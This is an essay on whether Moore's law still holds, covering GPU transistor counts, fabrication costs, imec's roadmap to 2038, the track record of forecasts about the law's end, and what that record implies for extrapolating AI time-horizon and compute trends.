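From the H100 to Rubin, the number of transistors per package grew 4.2-fold in four years. That is slightly more than two doublings, so by this count Moore's law still holds. But the area also doubled, so density doubled only once. Over the full ten years, the number of transistors per package doubled every 2.2 years and density doubled every 3.4 years.

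The transistor count rose 2.6-fold in the two years between the H100 and the B200. The second die contributed a factor of 2.1, and higher density only about 1.2. Both chips use versions of the same process.

Joining two dies costs less than making one die twice the size would, even if a machine could print one that large. Suppose fatal defects are scattered at random, with an average of one per ten square centimetres. A die of 8.58 square centimetres then works with probability e^(−0.858), or 42 per cent, and a die of twice that area with probability 18 per cent. For each working product, the manufacturer must make about 4.7 small dies or 5.6 large ones. The large ones use as much silicon as 11 small ones, so joining saves more than half the silicon. (Nvidia also switches off defective parts of a die and sells the rest, which raises both yields.) Moore suggested in his 1965 article that large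 systems might be cheaper to build from smaller, separately packaged functions.

The second die still costs as much as the first and uses about as much power. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), better performance has generally come with higher prices and energy use, unlike the gains in ordinary processors in the late twentieth century. Maximum power draw rose from 300 watts for the P100 to 1,000 watts for the B200.

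Buyers also get more computing power by buying more chips. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review analysis that calls the construction of data centres the clearest sign that easy gains are over. Six companies were on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice the record they set in 2025. This spending is weak evidence that chips are improving more slowly, because companies would also spend more if AI had become more useful to them.

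### The forecast for 2021

According to HPCwire, the last edition of the international roadmap, the ITRS, forecast that shrinking transistors would stop being economical in 2021. Features would be only a few nanometres across by 2020, and from then on it would be cheaper to build upwards. Manufacturers would turn transistors on end and stack them in several layers, which would raise density faster than Moore's law. The roadmap also forecast transistors with a gate all around the channel in about 2019.

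The industry kept introducing denser processes despite the wall. TSMC began volume production at 3 nm in 2022 and at 2 nm in late 2025. But the distance between gates has hardly changed. The gate pitch on imec's N2 is 48 nm, the same as The Chip Letter gives for the "5 nm" node. The forecast was therefore roughly right about the horizontal spacing of transistors, but wrong if it meant that nothing else could make logic denser. Designers reduced the height of the cells by removing fins and wires.

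Stacking arrived on time only in flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Flash already had stacked cells when the forecast appeared, and manufacturers now build more than 300 layers. Because flash repeats one simple cell, they can etch a hole through the whole stack and form many cells at once. Logic is harder to stack because neighbouring transistors differ and each needs its own connections. Samsung introduced gate-all-around transistors in 2022, three years later than forecast, and no manufacturer yet sells processors with transistors stacked on top of each other.

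### The rising cost of each generation

Moore had expected money to become the main limit. In 1995 he recalled that a furnace or a lithography machine cost about $12,000 when he helped found Intel in 1968, and he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. The new tools would process about as many wafers per hour as the old ones, but wafers had grown from 2 to 8 inches across, giving them sixteen times the area. The cost of a tool per unit of silicon processed would therefore have risen about 60-fold.

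The industry could afford the more expensive tools because components had shrunk even faster. Line widths fell from 10 micrometres to 0.25 over the same period, so the same area could hold 1,600 times as many components, and the tool cost per component fell to about a twenty-fifth. If density had risen less than 60-fold, the tool cost per component would have increased.

Moore worried that revenue could not keep growing as fast as costs. Chip sales had been about 0.1 per cent of world output in 1986. If the trend continued, they would reach 1 per cent in about 2005 and 10 per cent in about 2025, and equal all of it by the middle of the century. He thought sales were unlikely to go much above 1 per cent, and concluded that finances would increasingly control the rate of progress. In 2024 chip sales were about $630 billion, or a little under 0.6 per cent of world output.

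Factories also became more expensive, though more slowly than many people expected. Moore wrote in 1995 that plants then under construction would cost more than $2 billion. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the price of a plant doubles every four years, a new plant would have cost $64 billion by 2015. Samsung's new plant that year cost about $14 billion, and TSMC later put the cost of its 3 nm plant at about $20 billion. These plants also process many more wafers than the 5,000 a week that Moore assumed, so the cost per wafer rose less than the price of the plant.

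High fixed costs favour the largest manufacturer. For example, a $20 billion plant that ran for five years at 50,000 wafers a month would make 3 million wafers, and its owner would have to recover about $6,700 per wafer to pay for the plant. A competitor that could fill only half of an identical plant would have to recover about $13,300 per wafer.

About 25 companies made chips at the 130 nm node in the early 2000s. By 2017 only four were still building factories for the most advanced logic, and in 2018 one of them, GlobalFoundries, gave up its 7 nm process, leaving TSMC, Samsung and Intel. *Intel eyes dual-side power in 1.4nm push against TSMC* (Chen, 2026) reports that Intel and Samsung are both adopting techniques that are harder to manufacture as they try to catch up with TSMC. With so few competitors, a company that slows down has less reason to fear losing customers to a rival.

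A transistor gets cheaper only if density rises by a larger percentage than the cost of processing a given area of silicon. The last ITRS edition aimed to halve the area per transistor in each generation while raising wafer costs by at most 25 per cent, which would cut the cost per transistor by at least 37.5 per cent (1.25/2 = 0.625). TSMC's A16 process offers up to 10 per cent more density than the earlier N2P, according to a VLSI Symposium caption. If processing a wafer for A16 costs over 10 per cent more, each transistor becomes more expensive, though customers may still accept the increase for higher speed or lower power.

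In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), Kenneth Flamm found that the cost of making a transistor had fallen by an average of 20 to 30 per cent a year for fifty years. Most of his evidence for recent years pointed to a slower decline, but Intel's own figures showed its costs still falling quickly. Those figures deserve some caution because Intel was reporting them to investors during its delays at 10 nm. Google's claim that the decline stopped altogether concerns the price customers pay a manufacturer for chips. That price includes the manufacturer's profit, which can grow when few competitors remain.

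### imec's plan to 2038

The industry now plans to rely on shorter cells and stacked transistors. imec presented its new roadmap in May 2026. The years and most of the dimensions in the table below come from TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026), and the last column is calculated from gate pitch and cell height.

| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density compared with N2 |
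|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | about 2030 | 42 | – | – |
| A5 | 2035 to 2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

A 3.2-fold increase in twelve years is 1.7 doublings, or one every seven years. Moore's law would require a 64-fold increase in the number of transistors in that time. Even if manufacturers meet every target, the remaining factor of 20 would have to come from more silicon in each package. Products should also arrive later than the years given, because Wccftech reports that those years mark the end of development, not the start of production.

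The first step is to move the power supply to the back of the chip. In most of today's chips, power enters at the top and passes through 15 or more layers of metal before it reaches the transistors. The power lines take up space that signals could use, and they lose some energy. With backside power delivery, manufacturers bond the finished front of the wafer to a second wafer, grind away most of the silicon behind the transistors and connect the power from there. TSMC's A16 works this way. Chen reports that Intel is considering power from both sides for a later version of its 1.4 nm process.

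The larger change is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Logic circuits use two types of transistor, which currently sit side by side, and a CFET stacks one on top of the other. imec expects this to reduce the height of a cell from at least 4.5 wires to three. alwaysbecurious reports that Intel's experiments reduced the area of logic circuits by 30 to 50 per cent, which makes them 1.4 to 2 times as dense. Stacking two transistors can therefore at most roughly double the density, and manufacturers would have to add more layers to repeat the gain.

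The lower transistor in a CFET is difficult to contact, so imec treats backside power as a precondition for CFETs. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes a better method of contacting it from behind. The method insulates it from the silicon underneath early in the process, which leaves more room for metal. The current through the lower transistors rose fivefold, and the share that worked rose from 45 to 85 per cent, still far below what a product would need.

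Other laboratories have also built stacked transistors. *Samsung pushes vertical transistor design as chip scaling hits limits* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung's stacked transistors have a gate pitch of 42 nm, the spacing that imec plans to use from about 2030 to 2036. TSMC has demonstrated a test circuit of about 1,000 transistors.

The expected date for CFETs keeps moving back. *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an earlier imec roadmap in which CFETs arrived with the A10 node in 2028. In mid-2026 the likely starting point was A7, in about 2033. In November 2026 the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* that imec's chief executive now expects commercial use only in 2036, one node after A7. Some of the three-year difference may be the time between finishing development and starting sales, but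 the change of node suggests a real delay.

Companies can also stack finished circuits, which is easier than stacking individual transistors. 快科技 reports that Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip folds its logic into layers and reaches 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 53.5 per cent more than before. This presumably counts the chip's footprint, not the total area of its layers. imec plans to go further after 2030 by building processors as stacks of separately made layers. Only the densest logic would use the newest process, while memory, which gains little from it, would stay on a cheaper one.

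Imec expects transistor channels only a few atoms thick in about 2041, at the end of the roadmap. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) reports that the first processor made from materials this thin had 115 transistors in 2017, and that transistor counts have since roughly doubled every two years, which would give 1,840 in 2025. That is fewer than Intel's first processor had in 1971, and the new chips run about 100 times slower than their silicon counterparts.

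### Whether Moore's law is dead

People who call Moore's law dead usually mean that its price or its schedule no longer holds. When Jensen Huang said so in 2022, he was explaining why Nvidia's new graphics cards were expensive. He meant that the chip performance available for the same money no longer doubled every year and a half. His version combines the best-known form of the law, which is about performance, with a claim about cost.

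Charles Leiserson, a computer scientist at MIT, puts the end earlier, in 2016, according to Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink*. His main evidence is that Intel took five years instead of two to get from 14 to 10 nm. The step was larger than usual, with a 2.7-fold increase in density, but that still meant doubling only every three and a half years. TSMC offered similar density a year sooner, so Intel's schedule is better evidence for when the two-year pace ended at Intel than for when it ended across the industry.

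Defenders of Moore's law count transistors, however they are added. The last ITRS edition stated that observers had repeatedly mistaken the end of one scaling method for the end of the law. Fin-shaped transistors had replaced flat ones, and the ITRS expected stacked layers to come next. These changes of method answer forecasts that treat one obstacle as final. But a new method continues the law only if it also maintains the rate, and imec's own targets for logic density imply a doubling every seven years. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) accordingly describes the plan as a redefinition of Moore's law.

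Pat Gelsinger called the law alive and well while he ran Intel, but he was counting transistors per package. Intel's goal was a trillion per package by 2030. *Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies* (2025) describes the goal as a trillion transistors on a single chip, which would be far harder. At Rubin's density, a trillion transistors would need about 5,100 square millimetres of silicon, or six dies of the largest size a machine can print. Intel's largest product in 2022 had about 100 billion transistors, so the goal required 3.3 doublings in eight years, or one every 2.4 years. In 2023 Gelsinger said that the actual pace was closer to one doubling every three years.

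## What the wrong and the right forecasts had in common

Most people who wrongly forecast the end of Moore's law had found a real limit of one technique and mistaken it for a limit of the whole trend. Most forecasts that came true concerned quantities for which engineers found no substitute technique. Optimists were badly wrong too, usually because they extended a trend past an obstacle their own colleagues had described. These patterns are more useful for judging a new forecast than the number of times pessimists have been wrong.

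### The forecasts side by side

In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, forecast chips with 10 billion transistors and a 30 GHz clock by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*. The largest chips of 2010 had about 3 billion transistors, and desktop processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz. His forecast was about three times too high for transistors and about eight times too high for clock speed. His clock speed forecast already assumed some slowing, because speeds had doubled nearly every 18 months since the late 1980s, and eight more years at that rate would have raised them from a little over 2 GHz to more than 80 GHz.

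Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, had given the company an earlier warning in 1999. He presented a chart that compared the heat per square centimetre of Intel's processors with that of a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle.

The industry analyst G. D. Hutcheson and his father, J. D. Hutcheson, forecast in 1996 that Moore's law would continue. They argued that chipmakers had met one serious obstacle after another without being stopped. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, G. D. Hutcheson later put his record on Moore's law at 38 to 0. Those 38 successes are weaker evidence than they sound, because the forecasts were all about one trend and were not independent.

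| Forecaster | Quantity and forecast | Reason given | Assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallmark and Marcus, 1962 | Smallest device: 10 micrometres | Random doping, heat, cosmic rays | Failed: one faulty part stops the machine | Smaller devices within 20 years |
| Keyes, 1972 | Narrowest wire: a few tens of nanometres | Resistance, electromigration | Held: nothing conducts far better than metal | Right within a factor of two |
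| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | Shortest channel: 0.24 micrometres | Depletion layers meet | Failed: flat transistor, silicon dioxide insulator | Gates now about 15 nm long |
| Moore, 1975 | Components per chip: doubling every two years from 1980 | Little wasted space left | Mostly held: better packing could add little | Right rate, date five years late |
| Lithography experts, late 1970s | Smallest feature printed with light: 1.44 micrometres | Wavelength and lens | Failed: aperture and k1 are fixed | 36 times too large |
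| Moore, 1995 | Smallest feature with conventional optics: 0.18 micrometres | Materials absorb shorter wavelengths | Failed: finer features need much shorter wavelengths | 40 nm with 193 nm light |
| Hutcheson and Hutcheson, 1996 | Moore's law continues | Engineers overcame earlier obstacles | Held for transistor counts | Right |
| Industry roadmap, 1999 | Scaling might stall by 2005 | No known solutions to several problems | Held for leakage between source and drain, failed for the gate oxide | Clock speeds stalled, transistors kept shrinking |
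| Gelsinger, 2002 | Clock speed: 30 GHz by 2010 | Presumably past growth | Failed: heat stays manageable | 3 to 4 GHz |
| Industry roadmap, 2005 | Clock speed: 73 GHz in 2020 | Faster transistors | Failed: chips can use their full speed | 5.3 GHz |
| Mack, 2015 | Cost per transistor: may stop falling in 2015 | Repeated exposures cost more | Unsettled | Disputed |
| Last ITRS edition | Shrinking stops paying in 2021 | Building upwards becomes cheaper | Held for gate spacing, failed for cell height | Spacing hardly changed, logic still got denser |

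### Limits that engineers could get around

In a 2014 review that covers many of these cases, Markov described the supposed limit of lithography and then wrote that "some limits are formulated to be broken". Forecasters can often recognise such a limit in advance by checking which quantities in its formula engineers could change. The finest line that light can print depends on the wavelength, the aperture and k1, and engineers improved all three. Hoeneisen and Mead's minimum channel length depended on the insulator, the doping and the shape of the transistor, and manufacturers changed those too.

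The limit on leakage between source and drain is much harder to get around, because temperature is the only quantity in it that a designer can change. Moore's 1975 limit on removing wasted space was similarly hard to avoid.

The test is imperfect, and it doesn't show when a limit will be reached. Keyes's limit on wires depended on the metal, but his estimate held even after manufacturers replaced aluminium with copper, because copper was only somewhat better. Landauer's limit on energy passes the test easily but is too far off to help forecast the next decade.

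It is still easy to mistake a technique's limit for a law of optics. Chipmakers use 193 nm light to print lines about a fifth of a wavelength wide, yet McKenzie (2023), writing in Physics World, calls it impossible to project a feature smaller than roughly half the wavelength. Moore, whom McKenzie quotes, was more careful. He said he could never see further than the next couple of chip generations before some kind of wall, "but those walls keep receding". He set apart the speed of light and the size of atoms, which he saw no way around.

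Forecasters also mistook the limits of one company for those of the industry. In The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, the analyst Linley Gwennap declared Moore's law over "from an economic standpoint". The evidence was that costs were rising steeply while Intel's revenue in 2015 was only 2 per cent higher than in 2011. Intel did fall behind, but TSMC and Samsung had other customers and paid for several more generations.

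Some pessimists relied on a trend line rather than a physical limit. Semiconductor Engineering describes a chart from around 2004 that showed yield, the share of chips that work, falling with each new node. Extending the line past 180 nm implied that yields would collapse. Five nodes later, yields at 28 nm were good because manufacturers had added layers more slowly than expected and reduced the defects in each. The industry roadmap likewise predicted that memory would fill 94 per cent of a chip's area by 2014, but designers found many uses for additional logic.

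Whether a substitute exists depends on how broadly the forecaster defines the quantity. Nothing replaced a faster clock for programs that have to run one step at a time, but several cores were a good substitute for increasing the total work a chip can do. Kressel, in a paper for the OECD, describes this as the normal course of electronics, in which an established line of innovation reaches diminishing returns and unanticipated inventions then speed progress up again. A broad quantity can benefit from more of these inventions, so it should keep improving for longer than a narrow one. In an extreme example from Farsight's *Are we at the end of Moore's law*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others redefined Moore's law as computing power per dollar, which extends it back to before the chip existed and perhaps forward to whatever replaces silicon. That makes the law harder to refute but less useful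 for predicting how dense the next chip will be.

### What the bare record justifies

Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about chips except that the trend survived five decades, from 1965 to 2015. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns this record into a probability. The rule starts by treating every possible chance of surviving a decade, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After a trend has survived n decades out of n, its expected chance of surviving another is

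(n + 1) / (n + 2)

which for n = 5 is 6/7, or 86 per cent.

The result depends on what counts as survival. If the trend was a doubling every year, it ended in 1975. If it was a doubling every two years, the record begins in 1975, and four decades of survival give a 5/6 probability of lasting another decade.

A more serious problem is that the rule assigns the same probability to any two trends of the same age. In 2004 the clock speed and the transistor count of processors had both been rising for about three decades, so the rule gave each an 80 per cent chance of rising for a fourth. Transistor counts kept doubling, but clock speeds stalled. One failure at 80 per cent does not refute the rule, but an engineer who knew about current leakage had good reason to give the two trends different odds.

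The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed another rule in 1993, for estimating how much longer something will last. Someone who comes across a thing at a random moment in its lifetime has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it in the middle 95 per cent of that lifetime. Its age is then between 1/40 and 39/40 of its lifetime, so the time it has left is between 1/39 and 39 times its age. Moore's law was 61 years old in 2026, counting from Moore's article, so the rule gives it a 95 per cent chance of lasting between about 1.6 and 2,400 more years.

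In general, Gott's rule gives a thing of age t the following chance of lasting at least another time s:

t / (t + s)

Laplace's rule leads to almost the same formula as Gott's. For a trend that has survived 50 years, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 51/61, or 84 per cent, of surviving ten more, and Gott's gives 50/60, or 83 per cent. The difference disappears as the trend is counted in shorter and shorter periods. Someone who quotes both rules in support of a forecast is therefore counting one argument twice.

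Gott's range is so wide that its upper part includes impossible outcomes. After some 460 years of doubling every two years, a chip that has 100 billion transistors today would have more transistors than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Gott's rule gives the trend a 12 per cent chance of lasting that long.

The physicist Carlton Caves identified the mistake behind such results. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that Gott's argument is valid for someone who does not yet know the thing's age. That person can say that half of all things are in the first half of their lives, which is true but predicts nothing. Someone who learns the age should take their earlier beliefs about total lifetimes and discard the lifetimes that are already too short. The chance of lasting another time s is then

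S(t + s) / S(t)

where S(T) is the chance, judged beforehand, that such a thing lasts longer than T. This equals Gott's formula only if S(T) is proportional to 1/T, which means that no lifetime is typical. A human life obviously has a typical length. Gott's formula would give a 50-year-old an even chance of living to 100 and a one in three chance of living to 150.

Caves gives an example from baseball. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won a World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning one by 2005. If each of the league's 30 clubs has an equal chance every year, the figure is 26 per cent. The White Sox won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second estimate is better founded because it accounts for how many clubs compete for the title each year.

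Caves concludes that Gott's rule applies only to things with no identifiable time scale. In the earlier version of the paper, also called *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, he objects that Gott dismisses efforts to gather information about a phenomenon and find the laws behind it. Moore's law has identifiable time scales. Its doubling time and the distance between transistors together determine roughly how long shrinking could continue.

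### A bound from the size of atoms

On the densest chips, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nm apart. Silicon atoms form a crystal whose smallest repeating cube is 0.54 nm wide, and a repeating pattern of transistors can hardly be finer than that. The number of times the spacing can halve is

log2(48 / 0.54) ≈ 6.5

Halving the spacing in both directions quadruples the density, so 6.5 halvings double it 13 times. This agrees with the 12 or 13 doublings calculated earlier from the area per transistor.

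If density doubled every two years, a single layer would reach this bound in 26 years, around 2052. By Gott's rule, Moore's law has a 70 per cent chance of lasting longer than that, which would be possible only with stacked layers or larger chips. If density doubled every seven years, as on imec's roadmap, a single layer would reach the bound in about 90 years.

The result is not very sensitive to the choice of 0.54 nm, because a minimum twice as large removes only two doublings. But if contacts and wires kept gates at least 10 nm apart, only 4.5 doublings would be left. The calculation therefore gives only the latest date at which shrinking could end. The device-level forecasts went wrong by predicting when it would actually end with the confidence that only a latest possible date deserves.

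### Famous trends and forgotten ones

Moore's law is famous because it lasted. If it had ended in 1980 and some other trend had continued, people would now discuss that trend instead. A record chosen for its length is weaker evidence than the record of a trend picked in advance.

Suppose 100 trends each have a 70 per cent chance of surviving any given decade. After five decades, about 17 will remain. Someone who looks only at those 17 and applies Laplace's rule will give each an 86 per cent chance of surviving the next decade, though the true chance is still 70 per cent.

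Suppose instead that half of the trends have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a decade and the other half have a 50 per cent chance. After five decades, 59 per cent of the durable trends remain but only 3 per cent of the fragile ones. A survivor therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of being durable, and an 88 per cent chance of lasting another decade. So a long record can be evidence that a trend will continue, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much trends differ in durability, and nobody can learn that from the survivors alone.

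The failed forecasts of the end are similarly weak evidence against later ones. If ten people forecast the end of a trend for ten different years, at most one can be right, even if the trend is certain to end in one of those years. Nine failures would therefore not mean that the tenth forecaster is probably wrong.

Several other trends in computing lasted for decades and then slowed. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, lists the density of magnetic storage, the energy efficiency of computing and the capacity of optical fibre. The table gives rates for two of these and for single-core processor speed. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* takes the single-core figures from a 2018 lecture by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson.

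| Quantity | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Growth per decade, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a single core | 52% (1980s) | 3% (2018) | 66-fold, 1.3-fold |
| Computations per joule | 56% (1950s to 2000) | 31% (after 2000) | 83-fold, 14-fold |
| Bits per area of disk | about 40% (until 2009) | about 15% (2009 to 2014) | 29-fold, 4-fold |

Jonathan Koomey found in 2010 that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century. This trend explained more than 98 per cent of the variation in the data. Six years later, he and Samuel Naffziger of the chip designer AMD re-examined the data and found that the doubling time had risen to 2.6 years after 2000. The slowdown had therefore begun about ten years before Koomey published the trend. A trend fitted to fifty years of data can hide a recent change, even when the fit is close.

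Individual products can still beat the slower average. AMD reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the data and confirmed that the company had exceeded its goal of a 25-fold gain.

Disk makers ran into a limit similar to the one on leakage. A disk stores each bit in a group of magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary heat can flip them. Manufacturers can use a material whose grains are harder to flip, but then the drive has to heat each spot with a laser to write on it. Disks of this type came into large-scale use only in the 2020s, long after density growth had slowed.

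None of these trends stopped abruptly, so asking whether a trend will last another decade misses the most common outcome, which is slower growth.

### Evidence from many technologies

A better test than the history of one famous trend is to forecast many trends and count the errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies. They placed themselves at past dates, used only the data available by then, and compared their forecasts with what happened. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

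y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

The shocks accumulate. A bad year shifts all later costs, whereas in an ordinary fitted line the cost returns to the trend. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error after s years is

K² · (s + s²/m)

Forecast errors come from future shocks and from error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows with every year of extrapolation. With 20 years of data and shocks of about 20 per cent a year, a typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.6 after five years and 3.5 after twenty. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in successive years tend to go in the same direction, which makes real errors larger than these figures.

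With that correction, the model described the errors well, although it included nothing about how any technology works. Some trends did break, but Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They gave solar panels about a 5 per cent chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013, and prices have since fallen a long way. By contrast, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

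These results are the best support for extending trend lines. They also show that such forecasts should be given as a range that widens with time. The selection problem is smaller but remains, because a technology can enter the dataset only if someone recorded its cost for years, which people are more likely to do for technologies that last. The forecasts also concern cost, for which many substitutes are possible, so they may be of little use for predicting a narrow quantity such as clock speed.

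### Reasoning from causes or from similar cases

Forecasters disagree about how much weight to give to causes. A forecaster taking an inside view predicts from a detailed picture of how something works, while one taking an outside view ignores the details and assumes that the thing will behave like similar things. Muehlhauser (2013), who then directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used clock speed as a main example in *Model combination and adjustment*. In 2004, a forecaster taking the outside view would have noted that clock speeds had risen through several changes of technology and concluded that they would probably keep rising. One taking the inside view would have noted that energy use per computation was not falling fast enough for that. Muehlhauser concluded that questions like this call for an intensely informed inside view.

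A commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that this was hindsight. The inside view would count as a success, the commenter argued, only if nearly all experts who reasoned from causes had predicted the stall and had not wrongly predicted it before. The record meets neither condition. Sebastian Nickel's review found warnings but no firm predictions, and as early as 1969 Keyes had expected heat to limit the speed of logic. Reasoning from causes still did better than the trend line in identifying which quantity was at risk of stalling.

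Another commenter recalled that the stall had been obvious because light travels only 15 cm during one cycle of a 2 GHz clock. The stall did happen, but heat caused it. Markov points out that a clock cycle had already become far too short for a signal to cross a whole chip. Designers had got around that limit by dividing the work into stages.

The economist Robin Hanson defends the outside view. Muehlhauser quotes his argument that new mechanisms and theories are far too easy to invent, so people should first test them on familiar cases and rely on proven ones where they know little. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* quotes his observation that people who prefer an inside view usually explain why the present case is an exception. Several forecasters of the end of Moore's law did this, including Moore himself when he doubted lithography in 1995.

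Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Muehlhauser's institute, accepts the outside view for problems with many close precedents, such as how long a project will take. For something without precedent, he recommends reasoning from causes to loose conclusions only, and only where the evidence is lopsided. His main complaint is that people who take an outside view each choose a different set of similar cases and get different answers, which he calls "reference class tennis". This can happen with Moore's law too, since a new obstacle looks harmless next to earlier obstacles in chipmaking, but the trend looks overdue for a slowdown if the similar cases are disk density and single-core speed.

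Even the meanings of "inside view" and "outside view" are unsettled. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, relayed a summary of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's distinction, in which extrapolating the trend of the case at hand is part of the inside view. By this definition, "Moore's law has held for decades, so it will continue" is an inside view. A forecaster taking the outside view would look at how long comparable trends lasted, as Farmer and Lafond did.

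*The outside view isn't magic* suggests that disputes over which cases are similar end once a model explains the cases. For example, the leakage formula applies to every switch that works by raising and lowering a barrier, so nobody needs to argue about whether a new transistor of that type belongs with the old ones.

Where no such model exists, Muehlhauser proposes combining several outside views, weighted by how relevant each seems, and then adjusting the result using knowledge of causes. For clock speeds in 2004, suppose the outside views together gave odds of 3 to 1 that growth would continue, and that a problem no new material can solve turns up three times as often before a stall as before continued growth. Finding such a problem would then lower the odds to 1 to 1. A forecaster with those odds would not have predicted the stall, but would have stopped planning on 10 GHz.

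The factor of three is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it with a measured one. Another commenter objected that choosing and weighting the outside views already requires a judgement about causes, so the method brings the inside view back in. One reply was that forecasters can reduce their freedom to choose by fixing the list of comparisons before looking at the question.

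## What the record implies for AI trend lines

Forecasters extend trend lines in AI much as chipmakers extended Moore's law. Two of the best-known lines track how long a task AI models can complete and how much computing power chipmakers sell for AI. Both have been rising several times as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. The history of chips gives good reason to extend both lines by a year or two, because engineers often got around the obstacles experts had named. It gives much less reason to extend them by ten years, because computing power depends on spending that cannot keep doubling, and the evidence for longer tasks comes mainly from work a computer can check.

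### How long a task a model can complete

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates the human time for each of a large number of tasks, mainly in software, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple version of that curve,

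chance of success = h / (h + t)

where t is the time a person needs and h is the model's time horizon. If a task takes exactly h, the chance is 50 per cent, and if it takes a quarter of h, the chance is 80 per cent. (METR also estimates how steep the curve is for each model, which this version keeps fixed.)

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In March 2025, the best model's time horizon was about 50 minutes.

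*METR Time Horizons* cites METR's earlier estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, it doubled about ten times from 2019 to March 2025, and the increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours adds another five doublings. Moore also had about fifteen doublings on record when he forecast a slower rate in 1975, but they had taken sixteen years, compared with less than eight for AI.

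The estimated rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed.

Errors in the human completion times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons. If every time is wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with several corrections, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the current rate. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task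 length. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, who finish sooner, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

A doubling also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. At a doubling every seven months, the best models would have crossed this range between about mid-2022 and late 2024, so some of the growth in those years was less impressive than it looked. This does not explain the faster growth since then, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

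### How much computing power chipmakers sell

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and ChatGPT had set off a rush for chips. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips. The record is very short, with estimates starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers.

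As with Moore's law, the growth rate depends on what people measure. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) counts all available AI chips, not just new sales, and finds growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will fall towards that rate. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) measures the capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

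| | Transistors per chip | Time horizons | Computing power of AI chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | about 2 years | 3.6 months | 9 months |
| Growth per year | 1.4-fold | 10-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Doublings on record | about 36 since 1959 | about 15 since 2019 | about 6 since the start of 2023 |
| Main causes | Finer lines, larger chips, better packing | Larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning | More chips, better chips |
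| Possible limits | Cost, heat, size of atoms | Computing power, shortage of checkable tasks | Money, electricity, factories |

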